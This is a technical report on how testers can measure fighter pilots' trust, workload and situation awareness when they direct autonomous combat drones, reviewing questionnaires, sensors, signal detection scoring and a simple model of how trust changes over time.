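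Workload ratings also depend on memory. NASA-TLX asks for six ratings after a run: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well the person thinks they performed. Ten seconds of overload during a missile attack may not show up in those ratings if the other ten minutes were quiet. Scores can also change little when the task changes a lot. In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023), people searched for tornado survivors with four drones, or with eight drones over about twice the area. The average score rose only from 50.6 to 57.3 out of 100, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, although people found 91% of the survivors with four drones and 83% with eight. If a designer needs to know when the pilot was overloaded, a single workload slider during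 the run is more useful than six ratings afterwards, but it gives the pilot one more thing to answer.

Testers can measure situation awareness by asking questions that have right answers. The best-known method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The tester freezes the simulation without warning, blanks the displays and asks the pilot about the situation. The F-22 pilot might have to say which CCA is short of fuel, whether it can reach its position and still get home, and where a gap will open in three minutes. These questions test perception, understanding and anticipation separately, so the designer can see which of them a display fails to support.

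SAGAT doesn't depend on pilots' opinions of their own awareness, but it requires freezing the task, which is impossible in a real air battle. Pilots may also start memorising what they expect to be asked next. Varying the questions and the timing can help prevent this. In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025) froze the task at irregular intervals and each time drew 18 yes-or-no questions at random from a bank of 91. Yes-or-no questions are quick, but a guess is right half the time. Participants got an average of 4.87 out of six questions right on each level of awareness, which leaves little room to show that one display is better than another.

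### Recording what the pilot does

A simulator can log most behaviour without interrupting the pilot. The difficulty is that the same action can have several causes:

| Measure | What a tester might log | Another explanation besides trust or distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | The pilot tells a CCA to guard the left flank without a prompt | The task is tedious, or hard to do by hand |
| Compliance | The pilot accepts the fuel recommendation | The pilot is too busy to consider it |
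| Intervention | The pilot overrides a CCA or takes a task back | The plan has changed |
| Response time | The pilot takes four seconds to act on an alert | The pilot is listening to the radio |
| Cross-checking | The pilot looks up the fuel figures before accepting | Checking is easy and there is time for it |

Response time is especially easy to misread. Kohn and colleagues explain that researchers usually treat quick acceptance of a recommendation as a sign of trust. But when an alarm goes off in a task that the software normally handles, researchers treat a slow reaction as a sign of trust, because a person who relied on the software was not ready to step in. A tester who records only response time could therefore interpret the same four-second delay as trust or distrust. Evidence that slow reactions to alarms indicate trust is mixed.

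People tend to hand over a task when their trust in the automation exceeds their confidence in doing the task themselves. An experienced fighter pilot might think highly of a CCA's attack tactics and still prefer to make the attack. Asking pilots one extra question about self-confidence would keep the tester from recording this preference as distrust. Similarly, the tester cannot infer over-reliance from a high rate of compliance without knowing which recommendations were wrong.

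Trust ratings may not match behaviour, as in the Army study of 17 aviators, where trust scores did not predict use of the automation. The aviators, who averaged about 2,200 flight hours, flew four five-minute trials. They could switch on automation at any time for monitoring instruments, answering radio calls, tracking a target or managing fuel, and a prompt suggested it when their performance slipped. Ranes and colleagues gave them the Jian checklist after each trial and logged their actions during it.

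Delegation depended heavily on the task. The aviators handed over fuel management in 59 of 68 cases and tracking in 51, but radio calls in only 25 and instrument monitoring in 24. Compliance depended on how busy they were, with an average workload rating of 20.8 when they followed a prompt and 15.9 when they did not. Automation also tended to stay on longer when the aviators had chosen it themselves.

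The aviators used the automation about equally whether it was 70% or 90% reliable. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both levels seemed good enough. But the aviators may have barely noticed the difference, since each trial was short and the researchers created the two levels by adjusting how quickly and precisely the automation worked. They would more easily notice a CCA misidentifying three targets in ten.

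With so few people, a simple correlation between trust scores and use would have to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. The analysis also combined the checklist's trust and distrust answers into one total, which would hide any effect of distrust alone. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* finds that trust ratings and reliance generally rise together, but the strength of the link varies widely. Whatever the strength of the link, a designer who wants to know whether pilots will use a function needs to let them use it and count how often they do.

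Workload ratings also failed to track task performance in the Army study. Task scores were 1.06 points higher for each 10% increase in the time that automation was on, but workload ratings showed no detectable drop. The aviators may have kept watching the automation after handing over the work. A designer who saw only the workload ratings would have judged the automation useless, while the task scores alone might have suggested that it had freed the pilots to take on more.

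### Asking about trust during the mission

A questionnaire at the end of a run can't show when trust changed. Hartzler and colleagues therefore developed the Continuous Online Numerical Score (CONS), a rating from 1 to 5 that people can update at any time. In their drone study, a prompt also flashed 30 seconds after each rating. The researchers could then compare each decision with the person's most recent trust rating.

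Twenty-eight people, eleven with military service, flew four 12-minute missions. The software suggested routes for the drones, in alternating blocks of good and poor advice. People were more likely to accept suggestions without reading them when their trust rating was high, as the researchers had predicted. But they read 81% of the 841 sets of suggestions first, and accepted only 23 sets unread. Reading a suggestion took little effort, so even people who trusted the software had no strong reason to skip it. To learn more from cross-checking, testers need to give pilots a reason to skip it, such as another task that needs their time.

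Trust ratings had no meaningful correlation with performance. Participants ignored the prompt so often that a researcher had to remind them aloud, and these reminders may have added to their workload. A fighter pilot under attack would probably be less likely to respond.

Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, used the same score in a realistic F-16 simulator at CAE, a simulator manufacturer. The participants were 14 people with little or no flying experience and 14 pilots with military backgrounds, whose average age was 50. Each person directed four CCAs from a tablet through four missions against enemy air defences. In each mission, they had to decide which of five radar signals came from real targets and which came from decoys.

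The tablet combined the CCAs' sensor data into a confidence figure for each signal, and a figure above 80% counted as a recommendation to attack. In some cases the researchers made the figure misleading. Participants could check the figure by opening the data from individual CCAs. After each decision, a message told them whether they had been right.

Average trust was 3.82 out of 5 in missions with mostly good advice and 2.37 in missions with mostly bad advice. These averages give extra weight to ratings that people made soon after learning whether a decision was right, so they partly reflect immediate reactions. The difference is still large, which suggests that CONS can detect when advice has gone badly wrong.

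The statistics overstate how much independent evidence there is. For this comparison, Scielzo and Lin report F(1, 84), where 84 is the number of independent observations left after calculating the averages. Comparing each of 28 people with themselves would give F(1, 27). The analysis therefore seems to treat 86 missions as if 86 different people had flown them, and to leave out about a quarter of the 112 missions. The gap in trust is so large that a correct analysis would probably still show it. The study's correlations are less certain because they also pool several missions from each person.

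Scielzo and Lin also conclude that early advice anchors trust, because trust ratings for a mission that began with good advice and ended with bad advice resembled those for a mission with good advice throughout. The strength of this evidence depends on how many of the mixed mission's recommendations were good, and the paper is inconsistent about this. The text describes three good recommendations followed by two bad ones, so the mostly good advice could explain the high trust without anchoring. The table of missions lists two good recommendations followed by three bad ones. High trust after mostly bad advice would be much better evidence of anchoring, but the table assigns this pattern to the mission that the text calls consistently bad.

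Every mission in the earlier drone study had equal amounts of good and poor advice. People rejected more of the good suggestions when a mission opened with poor ones (an average of 2.68 against 2.05). However, Hartzler and colleagues found no differences in trust ratings or responses when they compared all four missions, so the evidence for anchoring is tentative. It would still be sensible for testers to vary whether a CCA's first mistake comes early or late.

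The CAE study found no significant link between CONS and performance, although its discussion section claims one. A version of the Trust Perception Scale-HRI, which participants completed after each mission, did correlate with how accurately they identified targets (0.41) and how often they followed recommendations (0.48). This doesn't show that trust improves performance, because bad advice would lower both trust and accuracy, producing a correlation even if trust didn't affect anyone's decisions. A better test would measure the correlation among missions with equally good advice.

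### Do body sensors measure trust?

Body sensors appeal to designers because they work continuously and don't require the pilot to answer questions. If they could detect trust, the software could show more of its reasoning as soon as the pilot began to doubt it. The main objection is that the sensors detect arousal (how alert or stressed the body is) or workload, and both change constantly in combat for reasons unrelated to the software. Ranes and colleagues left physiological measures of trust out of their study for this reason.

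Eye tracking has the clearest connection with trust, since people usually have to look at something to check it. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (Stites, Matzen and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people spent more time watching an automated parking system that they said they trusted less. In another experiment, with a self-driving golf cart, trust ratings, behaviour and heart measures hardly agreed. This difference may be because gaze closely follows monitoring, while heart measures respond to many things besides trust.

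Gibbs, Tanner and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Real-Time Model of Trust in Human-Machine Team Paradigms*, tried to predict trust from gaze, using data from 22 people in the drone study. They took the 30 seconds of gaze before each CONS rating and classed the rating as high or low for that person. Before high ratings, people tended to concentrate on a smaller area of the screen, which fits the idea that they were checking less.

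The prediction results give no sign that any model could usefully tell high trust from low, although Gibbs and colleagues call the method viable. The most accurate model was right 76% of the time. It caught every case of low trust, and 76% of its low-trust predictions were correct. A program that ignored the eye data and always answered "low trust" would get the same scores, because about 76% of the cases were low. A model meant to work across different people also performed poorly. An index of mental effort based on the pupil had no significant correlation with trust, and pupils in a real cockpit also respond to changes in light.

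Heart data from the CAE study are no more convincing. The simulator's metal shell interfered with the wristbands' wireless signal, and experimenters' mistakes limited the data to pilots. Scielzo and Lin compared heart rate in the 30 seconds before and after each message about a decision with heart rate at other times. On a logarithmic scale, the averages were −0.03 and −0.01, a difference of less than a tenth of the typical spread of about 0.28. The difference was statistically significant, but the analysis grouped good news with bad, so it could show that heart rate changes around important messages but not that it rises and falls with trust.

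Some evidence supports using skin conductance, which rises with sweating, to measure trust. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* links lower conductance to higher trust, but interprets the drop as a sign of lower mental load and emotional arousal. A pilot might relax because the software is trustworthy or because the enemy has turned away, so lower conductance may not indicate trust.

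Brain signals can respond to a machine's mistakes, but researchers have not settled on one that tracks trust. Stites and colleagues recorded the brain activity of people watching a simulated algorithm that was 60% or 90% reliable. The signal they expected to vary with reliability did not. A later signal was stronger when the more reliable algorithm made a mistake, which might reflect surprise. An earlier experiment with a similar task had linked trust to a different signal, which did not vary with reliability here. Researchers also need to match the recording to the exact moment of each event, which is difficult in a long air battle.

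Testers could settle much of the argument by changing reliability and workload separately. A sensor that measures trust should respond when the software becomes less reliable and the pilot's tasks stay the same, but not when the pilot gets a second task and the software stays the same. The CAE study varied both, raising workload by making some fishing boats hostile in half the missions. However, it lost too much sensor data to make this comparison, and the researchers suspect that the hostile boats added too little work. Until a sensor passes such a test with pilots, designers can reasonably use gaze as a record of monitoring, and heart and skin readings as rough signs of arousal, but they shouldn't label any of these as "trust" in the software.

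### Measuring trust in a live dogfight

A simulator can't reproduce the danger of air combat in a real aircraft. The Air Combat Evolution programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, used eye tracking and pilots' use of the cockpit interface to assess trust in software that flies dogfights. Highland, Schnell and colleagues tested measures of this kind in flight in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (2022). Nine pilots took part in an experiment with nine short combat scenarios. While software controlled their aircraft in a dogfight, the pilots monitored it and worked on a separate mission-management task.

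The researchers calculated three possible signs of trust during the flights: whether the pilot disengaged the software, how much the pilot cross-checked it, and the pilot's mental workload. Combining several measures with a second task is a strength, and Smith and Schnell also did this in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* when testing a cockpit attention aid. With a second task, cross-checking the software leaves the pilot less time for the mission. The drone study lacked this trade-off, as people could read nearly every suggestion.

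However, Highland and colleagues had not yet sorted the results into appropriate trust, over-trust and under-trust. To do that, they would need to know how trustworthy the software was at each moment. Disengaging it is a good decision just before a collision but probably shows too little trust during a safe turn. A pilot who hardly looks at the software might be complacent or might have judged it correctly.

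Workload is particularly hard to interpret in a dogfight. *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft* (Thompson, 2022) examined how pilots' workload varies with the phase of combat while software flies, including the distance between the aircraft and their relative positions. If the enemy gets behind the pilot's aircraft, workload could rise without any loss of trust. A fair test would therefore compare versions of the software in the same phase of combat.

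Highland and colleagues validated their signs of trust against conventional trust questionnaires. Agreement between the two is encouraging, but it can't show that the signs predict what pilots will do, because questionnaire answers can be only loosely related to behaviour. For flight tests, a record of each disengagement and whether it was necessary would be more useful.

### Predicting awareness from sensors

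Situation awareness is easier to measure with sensors than trust in one respect, because testers can compare the sensors' predictions with pilots' answers to factual questions. Smith and colleagues had 31 people, seven of whom had flown aircraft, carry out simulated flying tasks for 24 minutes. The participants wore sensors for brain electrical activity, blood oxygen in the brain, eye movements, heart activity, breathing and skin conductance. The researchers froze the simulation after each of 12 short trials to ask about awareness, then tried to predict the awareness scores from the sensor data.

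They judged the predictions by Q², which is roughly the share of the variation in new scores that a model can predict. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The first set of models scored 0.14 for perception, 0.00 for understanding, 0.26 for anticipation and 0.36 for overall awareness. Combining separate predictions from each sensor raised these figures to 0.21, 0.29, 0.34 and 0.41. Brain electrical activity and eye movements were the most useful measures, and a model with only those two scored 0.48 for overall awareness.

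The models may perform worse in a cockpit than they did in the study, for two reasons. First, the same people supplied the data for building and testing the models, so the results don't show how well the models would work on a new pilot. Second, each score was an average over three consecutive trials, so neighbouring scores shared much of the same data. A model could have learned from scores that overlapped with those it had to predict. The models did beat 50 versions built with shuffled scores, but shuffling also breaks up this overlap, so the comparison doesn't rule out the problem.

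Smith and colleagues say that the predictions may not yet be good enough for real-time use. If CCA software hid information because a sensor suggested that the pilot already understood the situation, a wrong prediction could remove information the pilot needed. Asking pilots questions while a simulator is frozen remains the safer basis for choosing a display, and sensor predictions can be tested alongside this method at little risk.

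### Matching measures to design questions

Every extra questionnaire takes up pilots' time, and every prompt during a run adds to the workload that testers are trying to measure. It makes sense to start with the design decision and choose the fewest measures that can separate the likely explanations. A reasonable minimum for CCA software would be:

| Design question | Minimum set of measures | Why one measure is not enough |
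|---|---|---|
| Does a new message overload the pilot? | A workload rating during the run, response time and flying accuracy | Pilots can feel busy and still fly well, or fly badly without noticing |
| Will pilots hand over a task? | Delegation, time that the software stays in use and a rating of the pilot's self-confidence | Pilots may trust the software but prefer to do the task themselves |
| Do pilots accept bad advice? | Each acceptance or refusal, whether the advice was right, cross-checking and a workload rating | Pilots may accept it because they trust it or because they have no time to check |
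| Does a display improve awareness? | SAGAT questions on perception, understanding and anticipation, plus NASA-TLX | A display may improve awareness only by demanding more effort |
| Do pilots monitor a CCA appropriately? | Gaze, interventions, performance on other tasks and a record of when the CCA needed attention | Frequent checks may be necessary, wasteful or a way to pass the time |
| Has a failure or software update changed trust? | The Jian checklist before and after, with separate trust and distrust scores, plus a quick rating for each CCA and a log of compliance | Ratings may change while behaviour stays the same |
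| Can the software safely adapt to sensor readings? | The readings, workload and trust ratings, and behaviour, from new pilots in runs that vary reliability and workload separately | A reading may reflect danger or effort instead of trust |

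## Judging whether a pilot's trust matches the software's reliability

Testers can check whether a pilot's trust is calibrated by deciding in advance which of a CCA's recommendations will be wrong, then counting how many right and wrong ones the pilot accepts. The counts also help distinguish a pilot who is too willing to accept advice from one who can't tell good advice from bad, which are problems a designer would need to fix in different ways.

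### Why a high trust score isn't the goal

Too much trust can be as dangerous as too little. *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, 2023) gives the example of the Boeing 737 Max, whose manufacturer and regulator trusted flight-control software that repeatedly pushed two airliners into dives after faulty sensor readings. Both aircraft crashed.

Trust can also rise without any benefit to the mission. *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022), the final report on a project for the Air Force, describes an experiment in which 60 people, each with a human or software partner, defended ships from missiles in a Navy training game. People told to treat the partner as a teammate reported more trust than people told to treat it as a tool, but they scored no better.

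Designers also can't judge whether trust is at the right level by subtracting a trust rating from the software's reliability. Suppose a pilot rates trust in a CCA at 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the CCA is right 80% of the time. A 4 is only three quarters of the way up that scale, although 4 out of 5 looks like a match for 80%. One pilot may also use a 4 to mean "I rarely need to check", and another to mean "better than the last version". The step from 3 to 4 may be a bigger change in trust than the step from 4 to 5.

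Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Calibration*, propose a game that avoids this problem. Players choose what share of a sorting job to give to a robot that can handle 20%, 50% or 80% of the pieces, so trust and reliability are both percentages of the same job. Even when the two percentages match, they may not show how much of the wrong advice a person accepts.

### Setting up the trial

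For the fuel message, the tester could set each CCA's true fuel state so that the recommended swap is right in some runs and wrong in others. The right and wrong messages should look alike and come in an unpredictable order. The pilot needs a way to catch a wrong one, such as a fuel-flow reading that doesn't fit the estimate, because otherwise the pilot could only guess. The simulator logs each acceptance and rejection, and records ignored messages separately, since the pilot may never have seen them.

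The pilot must not learn the answer before deciding. Feedback is usually best held back until the end of the session too, because pilots who find out after each decision whether they were right, as in the CAE study, can learn how often the software fails.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that accepting advice isn't evidence of reliance when the person's own first judgement already agreed with it. Testers can ask pilots for that judgement before showing them the software's recommendation. This takes time and may make pilots think harder than usual, so it would be sensible to do it in only some runs.

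In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by its wings and tail. Participants had seven or ten seconds to answer. They then received advice, which the researchers attributed to an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier trials with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

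Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which probably overstates under-reliance. They describe using only trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but they count 516 trials for the cadets. That is nearly all of the roughly 524 easy trials with AI advice that the design would have produced (236 cadets with five easy trials each, and AI advice in four ninths of them). The count therefore seems to include trials in which cadets had the right answer from the start and had nothing to change.

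### Scoring 200 recommendations

Suppose a pilot receives 200 recommendations, of which 160 are right and 40 are wrong. The pilot accepts 140 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. That makes 160 acceptances, or 80%, exactly the same as the software's reliability. But the two error rates are:

- Over-reliance: 20 of the 40 wrong recommendations accepted, or 50%.
- Under-reliance: 20 of the 160 right recommendations rejected, or 12.5%.

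Signal detection theory, a method for analysing how people tell two things apart when the evidence is unclear, separates the pilot's ability from the pilot's habits. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who check an AI system's output. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use it to score how people respond to advice. The hit rate H is the share of right advice that the pilot accepts (0.875), and the false-alarm rate F is the share of wrong advice that the pilot accepts (0.5). The function z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations:

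Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F) = 1.15 − 0 = 1.15

Bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)] = −½ (1.15 + 0) ≈ −0.58

Sensitivity describes how well the pilot tells right advice from wrong. A score of 0 means the pilot accepts both equally often. With a score of 1.15 and no bias, a pilot would judge about 72% of each kind correctly. Bias is the pilot's general tendency to accept or reject advice, and a negative score means the pilot tends to accept it.

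Three pilots who all accept 160 of the 200 recommendations could have very different scores:

| Pilot | Right advice accepted (of 160) | Wrong advice accepted (of 40) | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Sensitivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot in the example | 140 | 20 | 50% | 12.5% | 1.15 | −0.58 |
| One who accepts 80% at random | 128 | 32 | 80% | 20% | 0 | −0.84 |
| One who is always correct | 160 | 0 | 0% | 0% | About 5 | −0.24 |

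For the perfect pilot, the formula would give an infinite sensitivity. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends a standard correction, which adds 0.5 to each count of acceptances and 1 to each total. The correction matters most in small trials, where a pilot may face only four or five wrong recommendations and catch them all.

The pilot in the example makes 160 correct decisions (140 good acceptances and 20 good rejections). Accepting every recommendation unchecked would also have produced 160. By checking, the pilot rejected 20 bad recommendations but also 20 good ones, so checking was worthwhile only if accepting bad advice does more harm than rejecting good advice.

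Under-reliance could be as big a problem as over-reliance, or a bigger one. Berger and colleagues analysed about 41,000 decisions in areas such as medical diagnosis and detecting misinformation. When people initially disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. These averages give a sensitivity of only about 0.4 and a bias of about 0.6 towards rejecting advice. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* compared aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% reliable, and found that people's use of the most reliable aid fell furthest short of the best possible. None of these people were flying a fighter, and a pilot with less time to think might well accept more of the software's advice.

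### When one mistake costs more than the other

Suppose the software recommends attacking a radar signal. If the pilot accepts wrong advice, the CCA strikes a decoy. If the pilot rejects right advice, a real threat survives. Let p be the chance that the recommendation is right, D the cost of striking a decoy and M the cost of missing a threat. Accepting has an average cost of (1 − p) × D, and rejecting has an average cost of p × M. The pilot should therefore accept when

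p > D / (D + M)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If striking a decoy is four times as bad as the other error, because the CCA has few missiles left, the threshold rises to 80%. The table applies this rule to a pilot with a sensitivity of 1.15 and software that is right 80% of the time. The calculation assumes that the pilot's evidence follows a bell curve of the same width whether the advice is right or wrong.

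| Relative cost | Accept if the chance of being right is above | Right advice accepted (of 160) | Wrong advice accepted (of 40) | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A missed threat is 4 times as bad | 20% | 160 | 39 | 97% |
| Equal | 50% | 154 | 29 | 74% |
| Striking a decoy is 4 times as bad | 80% | 115 | 11 | 28% |
| A wrong strike is 99 times as bad | 99% | 2 | 0 | 0% |

The pilot in the example accepted 20 wrong recommendations, which is too many if responding to a decoy has serious consequences and too few if missing a threat does. In the second case, even an over-reliance rate of 97% can be the best this pilot can do. The last row might apply if the target could be a friendly aircraft. The pilot should then reject nearly every recommendation, so the software is almost useless for this task. Telling the pilot to trust the software more or less can't fix that. The designer has to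 raise the pilot's sensitivity by providing better evidence for each recommendation. Before the trial, testers should also agree with operational pilots on how serious each type of error is, so that nobody can choose the weights afterwards to make the results look good.

In Shaw's experiment on risk, thirty people each received $50 and commanded four drones that kept enemies out of a no-fly zone, while software commanded four more in a neighbouring area. Some could lose $10 for a poor score and others $40. People with $40 at stake intervened in the software's area more often and let fewer enemies through, but their scores were not significantly higher. Shaw concludes that high stakes may make people rely too little on automation and add to their own workload.

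The game's scoring suggests another explanation. When one of the more valuable enemies entered the software's area, the player gained 50 points if the software destroyed it, gained 30 for stepping in and destroying it, and lost 30 if it got through. If the software's chance of success is q, leaving it alone is worth an average of 50q − 30(1 − q) points, which exceeds the 30 points for a successful intervention only when q is above 75%. The threshold is the same for the less valuable enemies. Shaw reports how often people intervened but not how often the software would have succeeded without them, so some of the extra interventions may have been sensible.

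### Trust should fall only where the software is weak

Lee and See use the term resolution for how closely differences in a person's trust follow differences in what the automation can do, and specificity for whether trust attaches to a particular component or moment. Suppose the software makes 200 recommendations to strike, 100 in clear conditions, where 95 are right, and 100 among decoys, where 65 are right. A pilot who accepts 80 in each situation matches the overall reliability of 80%, but the pilot's trust has no resolution because it is the same in both. If striking a decoy is twice as bad as missing a threat, a recommendation is worth accepting only when its chance of being right is above 67%. A pilot with no other evidence should then accept the advice in clear conditions and reject it among decoys. Testers should therefore calculate error rates separately for each situation.

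The share of recommendations that are right can change even when the software doesn't. If software flags 90% of real threats and 10% of decoys, then with 100 threats and 100 decoys, 90 of its 100 alerts are right. With 10 threats and 100 decoys, only 9 of its 19 alerts (47%) are right. A pilot who learned to trust the alerts in the first setting would rely on them far too much in the second.

Shaw tested specificity with 161 students who supervised four simulated drones as they identified targets. In some groups, one drone was right only 70% of the time and the other three were always right. Students who didn't know this gave all four drones similar trust ratings. Other students knew each drone's accuracy in advance and received feedback after each response, and they distinguished the weak drone from the rest in their trust ratings. However, these students' own accuracy improved only slightly,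 and the experiment can't show whether the advance information or the feedback was responsible for the differences. In the earlier experiment, by contrast, fighter pilots told reliable drones from unreliable ones.

Agreement between aircraft can also mislead a pilot. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from two AI systems. Teams that started with the right answer switched to a wrong one 1.7% of the time overall, but more than 10% of the time when both systems agreed on the wrong answer. Two CCAs with the same software might mistake the same decoy for a threat, so testers should include some trials in which several aircraft make the same mistake.

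### Small samples and rare failures

Even 40 wrong recommendations give only a rough estimate of over-reliance. For the pilot who accepted 20 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the acceptance rate runs from about 35% to 65%.

A pilot can catch every wrong recommendation in a trial and still be prone to missing them. A pilot who misses 10% of wrong recommendations on average has about a 4% chance of catching 30 in a row (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.042). If a pilot catches all n wrong recommendations, the upper 95% confidence limit on the miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. For 30 recommendations the limit is 9.5%, so the trial can't rule out a miss rate near 10%.

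Only wrong recommendations count as exposures to over-reliance, so reliable software requires a very long trial:

| Over-reliance rate the tester wants to rule out | Wrong recommendations needed, with none accepted | Total recommendations if the software is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 580 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 1,180 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 5,980 |

These figures assume that the exposures are independent. Thirty exposures across three pilots provide much less evidence about pilots in general than one exposure each for 30 pilots, because the three may all be unusually careful.

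Testers can save time by injecting extra failures, but pilots who see the software fail every few minutes will probably start checking everything, and would then over-rely on it less in the trial than in service. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people over-relied more often on automation that was constantly accurate than on automation whose accuracy varied. Testers could instead give each pilot a long run of good advice followed by a single failure, without mentioning failures in the briefing. Ruling out an over-reliance rate of 10% would then take 29 pilots who all catch the failure, which may be more than a programme can book. A less demanding compromise is to report each pilot's first failure separately from later ones, and to test whether over-reliance rises as failures become rarer.

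### Reducing over-trust

Researchers have tried many ways to bring trust into line with reliability, but few of their studies resemble a pilot's working conditions. In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) surveyed 96 papers and found no field studies. Only eight of the laboratory studies explicitly recruited experts. They also found that weak measurement often made it hard to tell whether a method had worked.

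Telling people about the software's errors can affect their trust without improving their decisions. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) tested 70 people who looked for mines in sonar images. An aid with 83% accuracy marked suspected mines and raised false alarms on either 12% or 24% of the images without a mine. Designers often accept many false alarms in such systems because missing a mine is so dangerous. Participants who knew the false-alarm rate reported more trust but were no better at telling mines from other objects. After practice, participants were right on 84% of images without the aid and on 81% or 82% with it. An error rate doesn't help a person decide which alerts are wrong. Showing the software's confidence in each recommendation might help, if the confidence figures are accurate.

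Another approach keeps the person's judgement independent of the software's. Berger and colleagues had the person and the AI decide separately, and a second person broke the tie when they disagreed. In their analysis of existing data, this was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. But it did worse when the AI was wrong: the tiebreakers rejected the AI's answer in 47% of disagreements, while people who received the advice kept their own correct answer in 80%. For CCAs, asking a human wingman to break ties could therefore improve overall accuracy and still lead to more strikes on decoys. It would also add radio calls at busy moments.

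### Training aircrew to check a drone's targets

Training can improve aircrew's skill at checking what the software tells them. Hurault, Jarry and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters*, tested this with 40 French military aircrew with an average age of about 24. They flew a 15-minute low-level route in a virtual-reality cockpit. Every 90 seconds, a drone proposed a target with an image and a statement of where the target lay relative to a reference object. The aircrew had ten seconds to judge whether the statement was correct, and half were wrong.

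After the first flight, 18 of the aircrew spent 45 minutes at an ordinary computer judging 160 similar proposals, with feedback after each one. The other 22 did no training. Everyone flew again 24 hours later:

| Group | Errors before | Errors after | Response time before | Response time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 48% | 25% | 7.5 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| No training | 51% | 43% | 7.9 seconds | 7.1 seconds |

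The trained group improved significantly more in accuracy and speed. Workload ratings fell by similar amounts in both groups, so they did not show that the training had worked.

Guessing would be wrong half the time, so before training the aircrew did hardly better than chance. If they were equally likely to make both kinds of error, their sensitivity rose from about 0.1 to 1.35 with training. That is a large gain for 45 minutes, but the trained aircrew still got one proposal in four wrong.

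The study doesn't show whether training reduced over-reliance, because Hurault and colleagues combined accepted wrong proposals and rejected right ones into a single error rate. Aircrew who became suspicious of every proposal would accept fewer wrong proposals but reject more right ones. Half of the proposals were wrong, so the aircrew also had good reason to check each one. They might stop checking software that is right 95% of the time, however skilled they had become. A follow-up could use the same training, make wrong proposals much rarer in the test flight and report the two error rates separately. It should also leave more than a day before the second flight, to find out how soon aircrew need to practise again.

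## Modelling how trust changes with experience

The error rates from a trial show how well a pilot's trust matches the software at one point. Afterwards, trust keeps changing as the pilot sees the software succeed and fail. This also affects what the pilot sees next, because a pilot who stops giving a CCA tasks no longer finds out how well it does them. With a model of trust over time, designers can estimate how many good experiences it takes to make up for a bad one, and when a pilot is likely to stop using software that is worth using.

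### The loop between trust, reliance and experience

The loop has three steps:

1. Trust affects reliance. The F-22 pilot tells a CCA to guard the left flank if trust in it is high enough for that task. Workload and the pilot's confidence in doing the job personally also matter.
2. Reliance determines what the pilot observes. If the pilot delegates the task, the pilot can see how the CCA handles it. If the pilot keeps the task or takes it back early, nobody finds out whether the CCA would have succeeded.
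3. Observation updates trust. A success usually raises it and a failure lowers it, and the loop starts again.

The loop corrects too much trust more easily than too little. A pilot who trusts a poor CCA keeps using it, so they can notice its failures, at least if they are still monitoring it. A pilot who distrusts a good CCA doesn't use it, so they get no evidence that the distrust is mistaken.

### A worked example

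The Beta model, which Guo and Yang (2020) describe in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, is simple enough to work out by hand. It represents trust on a scale from 0 to 1 with two running totals, a for good experiences and b for bad ones:

Trust = a / (a + b)

Each success adds a fixed amount to a, and each failure adds a fixed amount to b. The starting totals and the two amounts differ from person to person. For most of the people whose ratings Guo and Yang analysed, a failure added more to b than a success added to a.

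Suppose the F-22 pilot starts with a = 7 and b = 3, each success adds 1 to a, and each failure adds 4 to b. The pilot delegates only when trust is above 0.65.

| Experience | a | b | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first task | 7 | 3 | 0.70 |
| After five successes | 12 | 3 | 0.80 |
| After one failure | 12 | 7 | 0.63 |
| If two more successes followed | 14 | 7 | 0.67 |
| If 16 more successes followed | 28 | 7 | 0.80 |

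After the failure, trust is below 0.65 and the pilot stops delegating. Two more successes would be enough for the pilot to delegate again, but the CCA gets no chance to achieve them, so trust stays at 0.63 even though the software succeeded five times out of six.

It would be wrong to conclude that trust would have recovered if only the pilot had carried on. Over many tasks the starting totals stop mattering, and trust settles at

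r × s / (r × s + (1 − r) × f)

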